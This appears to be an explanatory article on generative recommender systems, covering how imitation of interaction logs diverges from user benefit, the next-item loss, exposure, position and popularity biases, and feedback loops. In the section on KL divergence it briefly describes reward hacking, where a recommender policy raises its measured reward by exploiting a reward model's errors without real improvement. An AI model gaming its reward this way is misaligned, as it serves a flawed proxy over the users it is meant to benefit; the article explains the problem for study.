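# Why imitating logged user behaviour can fail to serve users: objective mismatch in generative recommender systems

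## How generative recommenders learn from interaction logs

A recommender system chooses which items (films, songs, videos, products) a service shows each user. In recent years many companies have begun to build these systems like language models. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, takes a user's past activity as a sequence and predicts the next item. This model, called a generative recommender, learns from the interaction log, the service's record of what users saw and did.

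In October 2025, Chidambaram, Xu and colleagues described a weakness of this approach on Netflix's technology blog. If a user tries a popular show and later indicates that it wasn't a good fit, a model that only imitates the user's behaviour might keep recommending similar shows, because the log records that the user chose it. The user may have chosen it because of a trend or an outside suggestion, which might not appear in the log. Training a model to reproduce the next logged action, whatever its consequences for the user, is called imitation, or behaviour cloning. The gap between what this training optimises and what people want from a recommender is called an objective mismatch.

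### From log entry to sequence

The contents of a log entry vary by service. On the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, an entry records the video, its author and tags, the time, how long the user watched, the video's length, and labels for responses such as a like, a comment or a dislike (*OneRec Technical Report*, 2025). *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix model that generates a member's whole homepage. Each training example contains the context of the visit, the page Netflix displayed, and the member's feedback on it. The displayed page shows whether and where each title appeared. Without this record of exposure, nobody could tell a title the member passed over from one the member never saw.

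Engineers then sort a user's events by time and convert each one into tokens, the discrete symbols a transformer processes. For example, a member might have watched *Orange Is the New Black* for 50 minutes, 30 days ago. Written as a sentence, that event takes 16 tokens with GPT-5's tokenizer. GenPage uses four: the title, the type of action, a range for how long ago it happened and a range for how long it lasted.

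In *GenRec*, another Netflix system, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) by contrast write the history out as text and feed it to a large language model. Because text takes a lot of compute to process, they leave out events they consider uninformative, including very short plays, and compress repetitive ones. These and other measures cut the input from about 5,000 tokens to about 1,700 with almost no loss in ranking quality. This is sensible for predicting the next play, but a very short play may be the only sign in the log that a viewer was disappointed.

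Some generative recommenders are trained to imitate only the log entries that drew a positive response. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented HSTU, an architecture that Meta had deployed on several parts of an internet platform with billions of users. HSTU takes a user's history as a sequence in which each item is followed by what the user did with it. When the model learns to pick items, the next item serves as a target only if the user responded to it positively. GenPage's first training stage similarly uses only homepages that drew positive feedback. Such filters remove skipped items, but they would probably keep the show in Netflix's example, because pressing play looks like a positive response and the user judges the show only later.

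### Two ways to represent an item

The older method gives every item one token, an arbitrary number such as "movie 4200", and the model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each. HSTU and GenPage both use one token per item. Li, Salah and colleagues (2026) say in *IDs That Mean Something* that these raw IDs allow exact lookup and help the model memorise individual items. But the ID itself doesn't transfer what the model learns about one item to similar items, so a new item's vector starts untrained. The table of vectors also grows with the catalogue.

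The alternative is a semantic ID, a short series of tokens derived from the item's content. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta et al., 2023) introduced semantic IDs to generative recommendation with a Google system, TIGER. A text encoder turns a product's title, price, brand and category into a vector, and a smaller network compresses that vector. The system then finds the nearest of 256 reference vectors in a codebook and records its position as the first token. It subtracts that reference vector and matches the remainder against a second codebook, then does the same with a third. The result might be (7, 1, 4). If two products share all three tokens, a fourth tells them apart.

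Similar products should share their leading tokens, so (10, 21, 35) is closer to (10, 21, 40) than to (10, 23, 32). OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, also uses three tokens, but derives them from captions, speech and images, and from data on which videos attract the same users.

This sharing helps with new items, and it is also relevant to Netflix's example. When a model with semantic IDs learns from one logged choice, it raises the probability of the chosen item's leading tokens, so every item that begins with those tokens tends to become more likely too. This happens whether or not the user regretted the choice. One-token models can produce the same effect through the vectors they learn, if the users who pick the chosen item also tend to pick the other item.

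### Scoring the next item

With one token per item, the model condenses the user's history into a vector and compares it with each item's vector to get a score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. With semantic IDs, the model predicts the first token, then the second given the first, and so on. The item's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Trying every path through a large catalogue is impractical, so the system usually keeps only the most probable partial IDs at each step, a procedure called beam search.

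Training then lowers the next-item loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item the user actually chose:

L = −log p(next item | history)

Suppose the logged next item is the popular show and the model gave it a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the loss to 1.39. If the show has a semantic ID whose tokens received probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is also 0.20, and the three unrounded token losses (about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.69) sum to the same 1.61.

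This calculation doesn't include the user's later opinion of the show. The loss is 1.61 whether the viewer loved it or gave up after an episode and rated it badly. Over a whole log, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the logged choices. In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of imitation in general, that the model gives equal weight to items users enjoyed and to accidental clicks.

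### A retrieval stage, or the whole recommender

Large services have traditionally recommended items in stages. A retrieval model reduces the catalogue to perhaps a few hundred candidates, and a separate ranking model, which uses more compute, puts them in order. Rajput and colleagues built TIGER for retrieval. HSTU can do retrieval by predicting items or ranking by predicting the user's actions.

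OneRec replaces the sequence of stages with one model that generates the videos to show. By mid-2025 it handled about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version, and had raised the time users spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively. GenPage generates rows and titles together, in the order in which they appear on the page. In a live test against Netflix's existing system, Wang and colleagues measured a 0.24% gain in the company's core metric for engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time or session length. GenRec is still a ranker, though it can score the entire catalogue in a single pass. It improved Netflix's core online metric by 0.006% in a four-week test on about a tenth of traffic. All of these models were trained with more than plain imitation, so the gains don't show what imitation achieves alone. They also don't measure how users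 judged the recommendations afterwards.

By 2026 the approach had spread well beyond these companies. The GenRec paper cites PLUM at YouTube, GLIDE for podcasts at Spotify and PinRec at Pinterest. *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (Gusak and Frolov, 2026) also lists Taobao and Tencent as adopters of semantic IDs.

The choice of deployment affects objective mismatch because a separate ranker with a better objective can push a poor candidate down the list before anyone sees it. An end-to-end system has no second model to do this unless its developers add one, as OneRec's did with an optional selection step. Kuaishou's engineers still abandoned the separate stages because they count hundreds of competing goals on the platform, from users, creators and the company, and different stages were optimised for these in conflicting ways. They also concede that nobody has properly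 defined which objective corresponds to a "good" recommendation.

### Imitation first, then post-training

Developers of language models usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on chosen example answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

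Generative recommenders are trained in roughly the same order as language models, with imitation first and post-training afterwards. Wang and colleagues say that GenPage's first stage, which pairs a user's context with a successful page, looks more like supervised fine-tuning than a language model's pretraining. They call it "pretraining" because the model starts from scratch. They also say that this stage mainly teaches GenPage to imitate Netflix's production system. Users chose from what an earlier recommender showed them, so the new model learns to reproduce some of that recommender's decisions along with the users' own.

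Post-training adds a signal about the quality of the outcome. Netflix's fine-tuning method gives more weight to logged choices that turned out well, and OneRec's developers use reinforcement learning with a predicted preference score as the reward.

In the Netflix post, Chidambaram and colleagues discuss several limits of the comparison with language models. An annotator can read two answers to the same question and say which is better, but Netflix can't reasonably ask its members to assess hundreds of films they haven't seen, or to relive months of viewing with different recommendations. Viewing histories also have less structure than sentences. Swapping two events often leaves a history plausible, which makes it hard to learn what a user would think of an unfamiliar title. A better first stage also doesn't guarantee a better product. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable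 and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, scaled a Netflix model from 2 million to 1 billion parameters and found that pretraining gains did not automatically carry over to the applications built on it.

### Policy, reward and KL divergence

Work on post-training uses terms from reinforcement learning. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of recommending item a to a user with history s. The logging policy is the process, often unknown, that produced the choices in the log. A reward r(s, a) measures how well a recommendation turned out, and a policy's value is the average reward its recommendations would receive. A reward model predicts the reward of untried recommendations.

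Here is an invented example with one user, three titles and rewards from 1 to 5.

| Title | Old policy | New policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular thriller | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Quiet drama | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Documentary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |

The old policy has a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.9. The new policy has a value of 3.6, mostly because it recommends the thriller less often.

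KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the new policy has moved from the old. For each title one multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, and then adds up the results:

0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.19

Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Developers often penalise or limit divergence in post-training because a reward model is most reliable for recommendations like those in its training data. When recommendations differ more from that data, the policy may learn to favour items whose reward the model overestimates. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises because of the model's errors, but what it was meant to measure does not improve.

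### Hit rate and NDCG

Researchers mostly test a recommender by hiding part of the log. *Universal Item Tokenization for Transferable Generative Recommendation* (2025) follows the usual procedure of testing on the last item in each user's history, tuning on the one before it, and training on the rest. The model must then rank the test item against the entire catalogue.

Hit rate at K (hit@K) is the share of test cases in which the hidden item appears among the top K. NDCG@K, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also depends on the item's position. With one hidden item, a case scores 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the item makes the top K, and zero otherwise. If the hidden items for four users rank 1st, 3rd, 7th and 30th, hit@10 is 3/4, or 0.75. The NDCG scores are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, so NDCG@10 is their average, about 0.46.

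Gusak and Frolov retrained SASRec, a 2018 design with one token per item, on a small public dataset of Amazon beauty products, computing the loss over the full catalogue. It reached a hit@10 of 0.088, compared with the published 0.065 for TIGER, which uses semantic IDs. Semantic IDs are therefore not always better than one token per item. But this dataset has about ten thousand items, while deployed systems handle between ten million and a billion, and Gusak and Frolov expect that which approach is better will depend on scale.

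In an audit of 124 papers, 88% relied on tests that hide an item from a user's history and score the model on predicting it, and 20% reported live experiments. High scores on these hidden-item tests may not reflect benefit to users, because the hidden item is itself a logged choice. If that item is a popular show that the user went on to dislike, a model that ranks the show first still gets full marks.

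### What counts as user benefit

User benefit means how good a recommendation is for the user, in the user's own considered judgement. Nobody observes it directly, and ratings, later remarks and return visits are all proxies for it.

Serving a user could also mean satisfying them at the time, or improving their long-term wellbeing, meaning the effect on their life over months or years whether or not they notice it. Suppose someone watches a whole season in one night, enjoys every episode and decides the next morning that they would rather have slept. The recommendation did well by satisfaction at the time but badly by judgement on reflection. Its effect on wellbeing probably depends on how often such nights happen. A demanding documentary could be tiring to watch but welcome in retrospect.

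Judgement on reflection fits Netflix's example best, because the user later calls the show a poor fit. This standard also leaves the decision with the user, but people misremember, and most never record a verdict. A wellbeing standard would cover harms that the user overlooks, but someone else would have to decide what counts as a harm, and interaction logs contain very little evidence about wellbeing.

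Companies' own targets don't exactly match any of these. Li and colleagues say GenRec aims for long-term member utility, which they treat as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. GenPage learns from a reward system that Netflix tunes towards long-term satisfaction through live tests. A series that a member binge-watches in one night gets a higher reward than a film the member watches for ten minutes. If the member regrets the lost sleep, the system has rewarded a recommendation that served them badly. Watch time can also mislead in more ordinary ways. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge in the Netflix post that people stop a favourite show because they have run out of time, and finish long ones without much enjoying them.

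## What next-item prediction learns and where it departs from user benefit

It is possible to work out exactly where the next-item loss is lowest, and so what a generative recommender would become if its training went perfectly. Take a group of users whose histories look the same to the model. Let q(a) be the share of them whose next logged choice was item a, and let p(a) be the probability the model gives to that item. Every choice of a costs the model −ln p(a), so the average loss over the group, summing over all items, is

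average loss = −Σ q(a) ln p(a)

Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits this into two parts:

average loss = −Σ q(a) ln q(a) + Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a))

The first part is the entropy of the choices, a measure of how varied they are. It doesn't contain p, so adjusting the model's probabilities can't change it. The second part is a KL divergence, with the logged shares in the place of the new policy and the model in the place of the old one. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p(a)/q(a) gives

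Σ q(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) ≤ Σ q(a) (p(a)/q(a) − 1) = Σ p(a) − Σ q(a) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when p(a) = q(a) for every item. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the logged choice probabilities. Chidambaram and colleagues use the same step to pull a model towards a target policy that favours high rewards, whereas in plain imitation the target is the logged behaviour.

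More data gives a better estimate of q, and a larger model can match q more closely. Netflix's GenPage had a lower pretraining loss as its developers scaled it from about 120 million to 900 million parameters, which means the larger models imitated the pages in the training data more closely. A longer or richer history also helps because it splits the group into smaller groups whose choices are more predictable, but the target within each group is still what those users chose. If engineers keep only choices that drew a positive response, q becomes the share among those choices, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

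### Three shows

The numbers from the earlier invented example can also describe a log. Among similar users, show A takes 60% of logged plays, and its viewers later gave it a mean rating of 2. Show B takes 30% with a mean of 4, and show C takes 10% with a mean of 5. Suppose for now that these ratings would hold for anyone in the group. A model that has learned the log perfectly and samples from it gets a mean rating of 2.9, like the old policy in that example. Here is how it compares with two models that fit the log less well.

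| Probabilities for A, B, C | Average loss | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (exact copy) | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (rougher copy) | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 (nearly always C) | 4.15 | 4.96 |

Training the rougher copy further would improve its loss and make its recommendations worse.

Assuming that the model samples is also generous, because recommenders usually show the items with the highest scores. A model that always recommends the most likely show recommends A and earns 2, less than the users managed by themselves. Always recommending C earns 5. On a hidden-item test that counts only the top recommendation, always recommending A scores 0.6 and always recommending C scores 0.1.

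There is a catch in this calculation, though. Each rating comes only from people who chose that show. The 10% who picked C may be enthusiasts for that kind of programme, and nobody asked the other 90% about it. Suppose the full set of ratings, most of which the log doesn't contain, looked like this:

| Users who chose | Share | Would rate A | Would rate B | Would rate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
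| B | 30% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The log contains only the ratings on the diagonal, 2, 4 and 5. Over the whole group, A would average 1.9, B 3.4 and C 2.6, so the best single recommendation is B, although C has the highest rating in the log. Sampling from the model would average about 2.4, because it matches the overall shares but can't predict which person would have picked which show. If a richer history let it predict every individual's choice, the average would return to 2.9, because everyone would get the show they would have picked anyway. Using the whole table to give each person the best show for them would raise the average to 3.5.

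### When the likelier choice is the better one

Imitation serves users if, among people with a given history, the items they are more likely to choose are also better for them. The model's ranking by likelihood is then also a ranking by benefit, and its top item is the best one. If A's rating in the first example had been 5 and C's 2, sampling would have given an average rating of 4.4, and always recommending the most likely show would have given 5. For a service that recommends only one item, it is enough that the most likely item is the best.

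In economics, revealed preference means inferring what people want from what they choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that can adjust its content and observe how long users stay, but can't observe how much they benefit. When users' choices do reveal what they want, engagement and benefit rise together, so the platform can safely maximise engagement. But when preferences are inconsistent, for example because users act on impulse, sessions can get longer while benefit falls.

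The condition is probably easiest to meet when people know the item well and nothing pushes them towards it, as when someone searches for an album they have loved for years. It is harder to meet when the reason for a choice matters. Someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that watch time can't reliably distinguish these reasons. Trattner also imagines a person who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend awaits test results. The interest is real, and the model may predict it correctly during those two weeks, but the feed may keep returning to the illness after reassuring results have ended that interest.

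Popularity can also be a poor measure of quality. If people judge items for themselves, a large share of plays is some evidence of quality. But *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017) notes that following the crowd takes less effort than assessing quality. The more people follow the crowd, the less a large share of plays shows about what they thought of the item. Fake reviews and automated accounts can also inflate popularity.

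Predicted choice may be least reliable as a guide to benefit among the items that a model scores highest. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on how platforms order their feeds, argues that the content with the highest predicted engagement often does badly on measures of quality, and gives clickbait, scams and misleading headlines as examples. Its explanation is that engagement measures immediate appeal, and the most appealing content is often the most disappointing. If that is right, predicted choice could be a decent guide to benefit for most of the catalogue but a poor one for the top-scoring items, which are the ones a recommender shows. The argument is about feeds ranked by predicted engagement, but it should also apply to imitation when the logged choice is a click, and less so when it is watching a film to the end.

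### Imitating the user and imitating the earlier recommender

So far q has stood for users' choices, but in practice it also reflects what an earlier recommender showed them. A title can have a large share of plays because people like it or because the service showed it to nearly everyone. Chen (2026) makes this criticism of Netflix's own data in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, arguing that views and clicks combine the quality of the content with the model's behaviour, how the service presented the title and the size of the audience it reached.

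GenPage is pretrained to predict the next row or title that Netflix's production system placed on the homepage, whether or not the member interacted with it. The member's behaviour determines only whether the page enters the training set, so the model learns to imitate the production system, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They add that pretraining doesn't directly optimise the size of the reward. They also warn that once GenPage is part of production, training repeatedly on pages from its own earlier versions could degrade it.

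Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*, tried to pull the two kinds of imitation apart in a music recommender developed at the Russian technology company Yandex. They describe each event by its context, the item and the user's feedback, and train the model on two tasks together:

- Next-item prediction: p(item | history, context)
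- Feedback prediction: p(feedback | history, context, item)

In the first task, the model predicts which item appeared. The researchers regard this as mostly imitation of the logging policy, along with users' unprompted behaviour such as searches. The context records where in the service each event happened, so the model can learn to distinguish recommended tracks from those users searched for. In the second task, the model is given the item and predicts the user's response, such as a skip, a like or the listening time. The researchers connect this task with users' preferences.

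One criticism of the common practice of training only on items that got a positive response is that it confuses how likely the service was to show an item with how likely the user was to respond well. A track that the service plays constantly and users like occasionally can produce as many positive events as one that it rarely plays and users nearly always like. Keeping the skipped and neutral events in the training data lets the model distinguish between the two.

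In live tests, the model raised total listening time by 2.26% and the likelihood of a like by 6.37%. These gains come from the whole system, which also uses histories of up to 8,192 events, so they don't isolate the effect of adding feedback prediction. Predicting feedback also only partly solves the original problem, because a like or a completed track is still an immediate response.

### Accurate predictions and falling satisfaction

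The item a user is more likely to choose next may be the better recommendation today but stop being better after the service has recommended it many times. Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto modelled this problem mathematically in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026 and explained it for a general audience in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*.

In Knight's model, enjoyment depends on quality and familiarity. It first rises and then falls with familiarity, because people need some exposure to a style to appreciate it but tire of it after too much. Earlier economic work on acquired taste assumed that familiarity always adds to enjoyment. Knight also assumes that a curator, human or algorithmic, chooses what people encounter and tries to maximise engagement. A song could therefore get high engagement because it is excellent or because listeners have heard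 just enough of its style, and low engagement because it is bad or merely unfamiliar.

Knight describes two ways a curator can fail. A short-sighted curator correctly models how familiarity affects taste but optimises for results over weeks or months, while tastes change over years. It stops recommending unfamiliar styles before listeners have had time to like them. A misspecified curator uses the wrong causal model, treating engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignoring how its past recommendations affect what people now enjoy. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that this curator's exploration rate, or how often it tries something new, eventually falls to zero. In a pattern Knight calls straddling, the curator alternates between a good item that it has overexposed and a worse one that it shows just often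 enough to confirm that it is worse. It never learns that a rest would restore people's enjoyment of the good one.

The misspecified curator's predictions can still be arbitrarily accurate. It recommends the same material, listeners tire of it at the predicted rate, and the new data match the forecast. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The predictions are correct as long as the curator's behaviour stays the same, and the data contain no evidence of what would happen if it changed.

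Moderate errors can help in this setting. When the curator sometimes recommends something that doesn't look promising, people get a break from overplayed items and a chance to come to like unfamiliar ones. Long-run welfare in the model rises with a little noise, then falls as the recommendations become too random. Knight checked the mathematical results by running a thousand simulated trials.

All of this is theory, with no human participants or subscriber data. Salvador (2026) stresses in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that errors help only under the model's assumptions, and that a platform could add variety on purpose. The inverted U has independent support from an analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, cited in *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper on repeated exposure to music. That analysis is evidence about how liking changes with exposure,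 but it doesn't establish that tastes for whole genres form as slowly as Knight supposes, or that any existing service has fallen into the trap.

Knight's curators maximise engagement, whereas a pure imitator copies choices, so the result doesn't automatically apply to imitators. A generative recommender reads the user's history in order, so it could learn that people drop a song after hearing it too often. But it would be predicting the fatigue, like Knight's misspecified curator, and the next-item loss doesn't reward it for holding the song back before the fatigue sets in.

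### The case for imitation

Despite these problems, imitation has the practical advantage of needing no reward, so it can use every logged choice, including the great majority that nobody rated. It also avoids the errors in rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the same person may rate the same item differently from one session to the next, depending on mood or attention.

Imitation also keeps the model's recommendations close to items that people choose. When training lowers the probability of logged items, much of that probability moves to items the user never picked. Chidambaram and colleagues say that people typically like these items less, because people select what suits them. A group that chose among shows A, B and C may have passed over thousands of other titles, and would probably have liked most of them less than any of the three.

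The second table shows that a naive correction can do worse than imitation. A developer who trusted the logged ratings would recommend C to everybody and score 2.6, while a model that predicted each person's choice would score 2.9. The best recommendation for the group, B, would score 3.4, but finding it requires ratings that the log doesn't have.

Imitation training is also stable, because the target stays fixed while the model learns. On the MovieLens 20M collection of film ratings, Chidambaram and colleagues compared an imitating model with versions trained further against a reward model, using two standard methods, PPO and DPO. They tested only on hidden films that the user had rated at least 4.5 out of 5. The imitating model had an NDCG@10 of 0.175, against 0.116 for PPO and 0.020 for DPO. Users had chosen to watch all of those films, so the test favours models that stay close to the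 log, and it can't show whether PPO or DPO found good films the users had never tried. Such films are unlikely to explain a drop as large as DPO's, though.

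## How trends, outside suggestions and past recommendations shape the log

Before a user plays a title, it has to be in the catalogue and the user has to come across it, usually because the service displays it on a page. Something then has to make it stand out from the titles around it, such as a trend, a friend's remark, a news story or an advertisement. The log records the play, but it often omits the title's position on the page and almost never includes the friend's remark.

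*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes four ways this process distorts the data: selection bias, exposure bias, position bias and conformity bias. Selection bias arises because users decide what to try and what to rate, which is why most of the ratings were missing in the three-show example.

### Exposure and position

Exposure bias arises because people can only choose items they come across. Suppose a service adds two new titles, A and B, unrelated to the earlier three shows. Among 1,000 users with similar histories, it shows A to 900, of whom 270 play it, and B to the other 100, of whom 50 play it. A has 84% of the plays, so a model that imitates this log perfectly gives A a probability of 0.84 and B 0.16. But half of the people who saw B played it, compared with 30% of those who saw A.

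The training target is proportional to a product of two quantities:

q(a) ∝ (share of users who saw a) × (share of those users who played it)

For A this is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The service controls the first factor, so it can raise a title's share of the target by showing the title to more people, even if no one likes it more.

The next-item loss also doesn't distinguish a title the user rejected from one the user never saw, because raising the chosen title's probability lowers the probability of both.

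Position bias affects the second factor. People choose items near the top of a list more often, even when items further down would suit them equally well. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this by multiplying each item's appeal by n^−0.8, where n is its place in the list. The paper uses this formula because it approximates the measured effect of rank on clicks. An item in tenth place keeps about 16% of its appeal. An item with an appeal of 0.5 in first place beats one with an appeal of 0.8 in second, because 0.8 × 2^−0.8 is about 0.46.

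When a user chooses a less appealing item because it was listed first, the log records only the choice. If an earlier recommender put that item first because it predicted a click, the click appears to confirm the prediction. A model that receives each item's position as an input could learn to allow for this effect, but a plain sequence of chosen items doesn't include positions.

### What other people chose

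Conformity bias means that a choice or rating reflects other people's opinions more than the user's own preference. It is hard to measure on a real service because nobody can rerun the same month with the same users to see whether the same titles become hits.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with a website they built, often called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

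In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant, so the visible download counts were the only systematic difference between the worlds and the independent group. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, so hits were bigger and unpopular songs did worse. Success was also less predictable, as a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group.

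In the second experiment, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability both rose further. The layout, order and prominence of the counts all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from conformity and how much from position. This setup is probably closer to a commercial service, though, where popular titles usually get the best places.

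Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. The eight logs would therefore give a generative recommender eight different training targets, even though they came from similar people choosing among identical songs. A model trained on one world's log would learn that world's hits, and more data from the same world wouldn't correct the bias.

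*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity shown to participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

### How people arrive and why they choose

Some newer datasets record how each user reached an item. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) contains 4.79 billion interactions from a million users of Yandex's music service. A flag on each interaction shows whether the user found the track independently, which the dataset calls organic, or through a recommendation. Recommendations account for 48.74% of the listens, 42.30% of the likes and 48.47% of the dislikes.

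Dividing likes by listens gives about 2.2 likes per hundred organic listens and 1.7 per hundred recommended ones. This may be because people choose better for themselves than the recommender does, or because they search mostly for music they already know they like. Both groups have about 0.25 dislikes per hundred listens.

Before Yambda's release, Khrylchenko and colleagues knew of no public dataset that met their needs, which included covering both kinds of event. They built a private dataset with over 300 billion interactions and describe Yambda as similar but much smaller.

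But the flag records how someone reached an item, not why they chose it, so an organic play can still follow an outside suggestion. The writer George Saunders promoted his book *Tenth of December* on the television programme *The Colbert Report* in January 2013, and many people then visited the book's Amazon page. A viewer who typed the title into the search box would count as organic traffic, although the television appearance prompted the visit.

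Conversely, people sometimes click on recommendations for items they would have found anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) introduce this problem with the Saunders story in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*. They also give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but may have wanted a hat all along.

"Estimating the causal impact of recommendation systems from observational data" analysed nine months of browsing on Amazon in 2013 and 2014, covering 2.1 million users and 23.4 million product visits. About 30% of the visits came through recommendations. To estimate how many of these the recommendations caused, the study looked for products whose traffic suddenly rose to at least five times its usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed roughly the same. If interest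 in a recommended product hasn't changed, any extra clicks on it come from people who saw the recommendation only because of the surge.

Sharma and colleagues found more than 4,000 such surges. About 3% of the extra visitors clicked on a recommendation, much lower than the usual click rate on the same pages. From this gap, they estimate that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. If that held across the whole site, recommendations would have caused about 8% of visits, not 30%. This agrees with a randomised experiment they cite, in which recommendations raised page views on a Latin American shopping site by 5% to 9%.

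This estimate may not hold elsewhere, because it covers one list, "Customers who bought this also bought", which wasn't personalised. Where it does hold, the log reflects users' own intentions much more than the share of recommended clicks suggests. The products with surges were unusually popular, and requiring stable demand tended to select less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimated effect. Shoppers often arrive with a purpose, whereas someone watching an endless feed of short videos has usually not planned to see any particular one, so recommendations there probably cause a much larger share of plays.

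### Popularity inside generative models

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour frequently chosen items over less common ones that would suit the user better. A generative recommender can learn this bias from the log, and recent measurements suggest that these models also amplify it.

*Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three generative recommenders and found that the most popular 20% of items filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists. For one of them, LC-Rec, the hit rate at 10 was up to 45 times higher for popular items than for the rest. Increasing that model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters didn't remove its bias towards popular items.

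Part of the concentration comes from showing only the highest-scoring items, since a service with room for one title would show A every time and never B. Yin and colleagues attribute the rest to semantic IDs. They argue that the model inflates the popular token's advantage by some factor at each step where the IDs of a popular and a niche item differ. These factors multiply, so a factor of 1.5 at each of three steps would multiply the popular item's advantage by 1.5³, or about 3.4.

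*Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) reports measurements that fit this account. Popularity bias grew at every token, with an average amplification of 246% for the most popular group of tokens. The effect was stronger for later tokens, which capture finer differences between items.

The theoretical explanation is less convincing than the measurements. Yin and colleagues argue that niche tokens are so rarely the correct answer that training mostly pushes their probability down. But the average push on a token's score is proportional to its share in the log minus the probability the model gives it, so the downward push stops once the probability falls to that share. Exaggerating the log's frequencies also increases the next-item loss, as the earlier proof showed. The amplification therefore probably comes from imperfect learning, such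 as having too few examples of niche items.

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy, Ghost, which assigns semantic IDs to popular items first. Each niche item then takes the ID of the most similar popular item and adds further tokens, so the two compete at only one predictable point. Training also penalises the model for giving high probability to popular items when the correct item is niche. Ghost substantially reduced popularity bias with a slight loss of overall accuracy. The accuracy tests used logged choices, so they can't show whether the extra niche items would leave users better or worse off.

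### Recommenders trained on their own output

When a service retrains its recommender, the new data include choices that the old version influenced. In this feedback loop, a small initial advantage can grow with each round.

Chaney and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with 100 users and ten new items per round. Each user had a fixed true utility for each item, so the researchers could calculate how well the recommendations served users. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew the true utilities. When they trained each system once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the level seen under the ideal recommender. When they retrained in every round, all the systems except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal one did, without a matching gain in utility. The users who lost the most utility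 generally became the most like their nearest neighbours.

The lack of gains may be partly due to the set-up. The simulated users knew, on average, 98% of an item's utility before choosing it, so a recommender could add little information. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) objected instead to how Chaney's team measured similarity. The team paired each user with the one the algorithm considered most similar, and these pairs changed with each retraining. When the critics paired users by their true preferences, they no longer found that every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. The objection doesn't apply to another of the original results, in which Chaney's team paired users at random and found that all the non-random systems still made them more alike.

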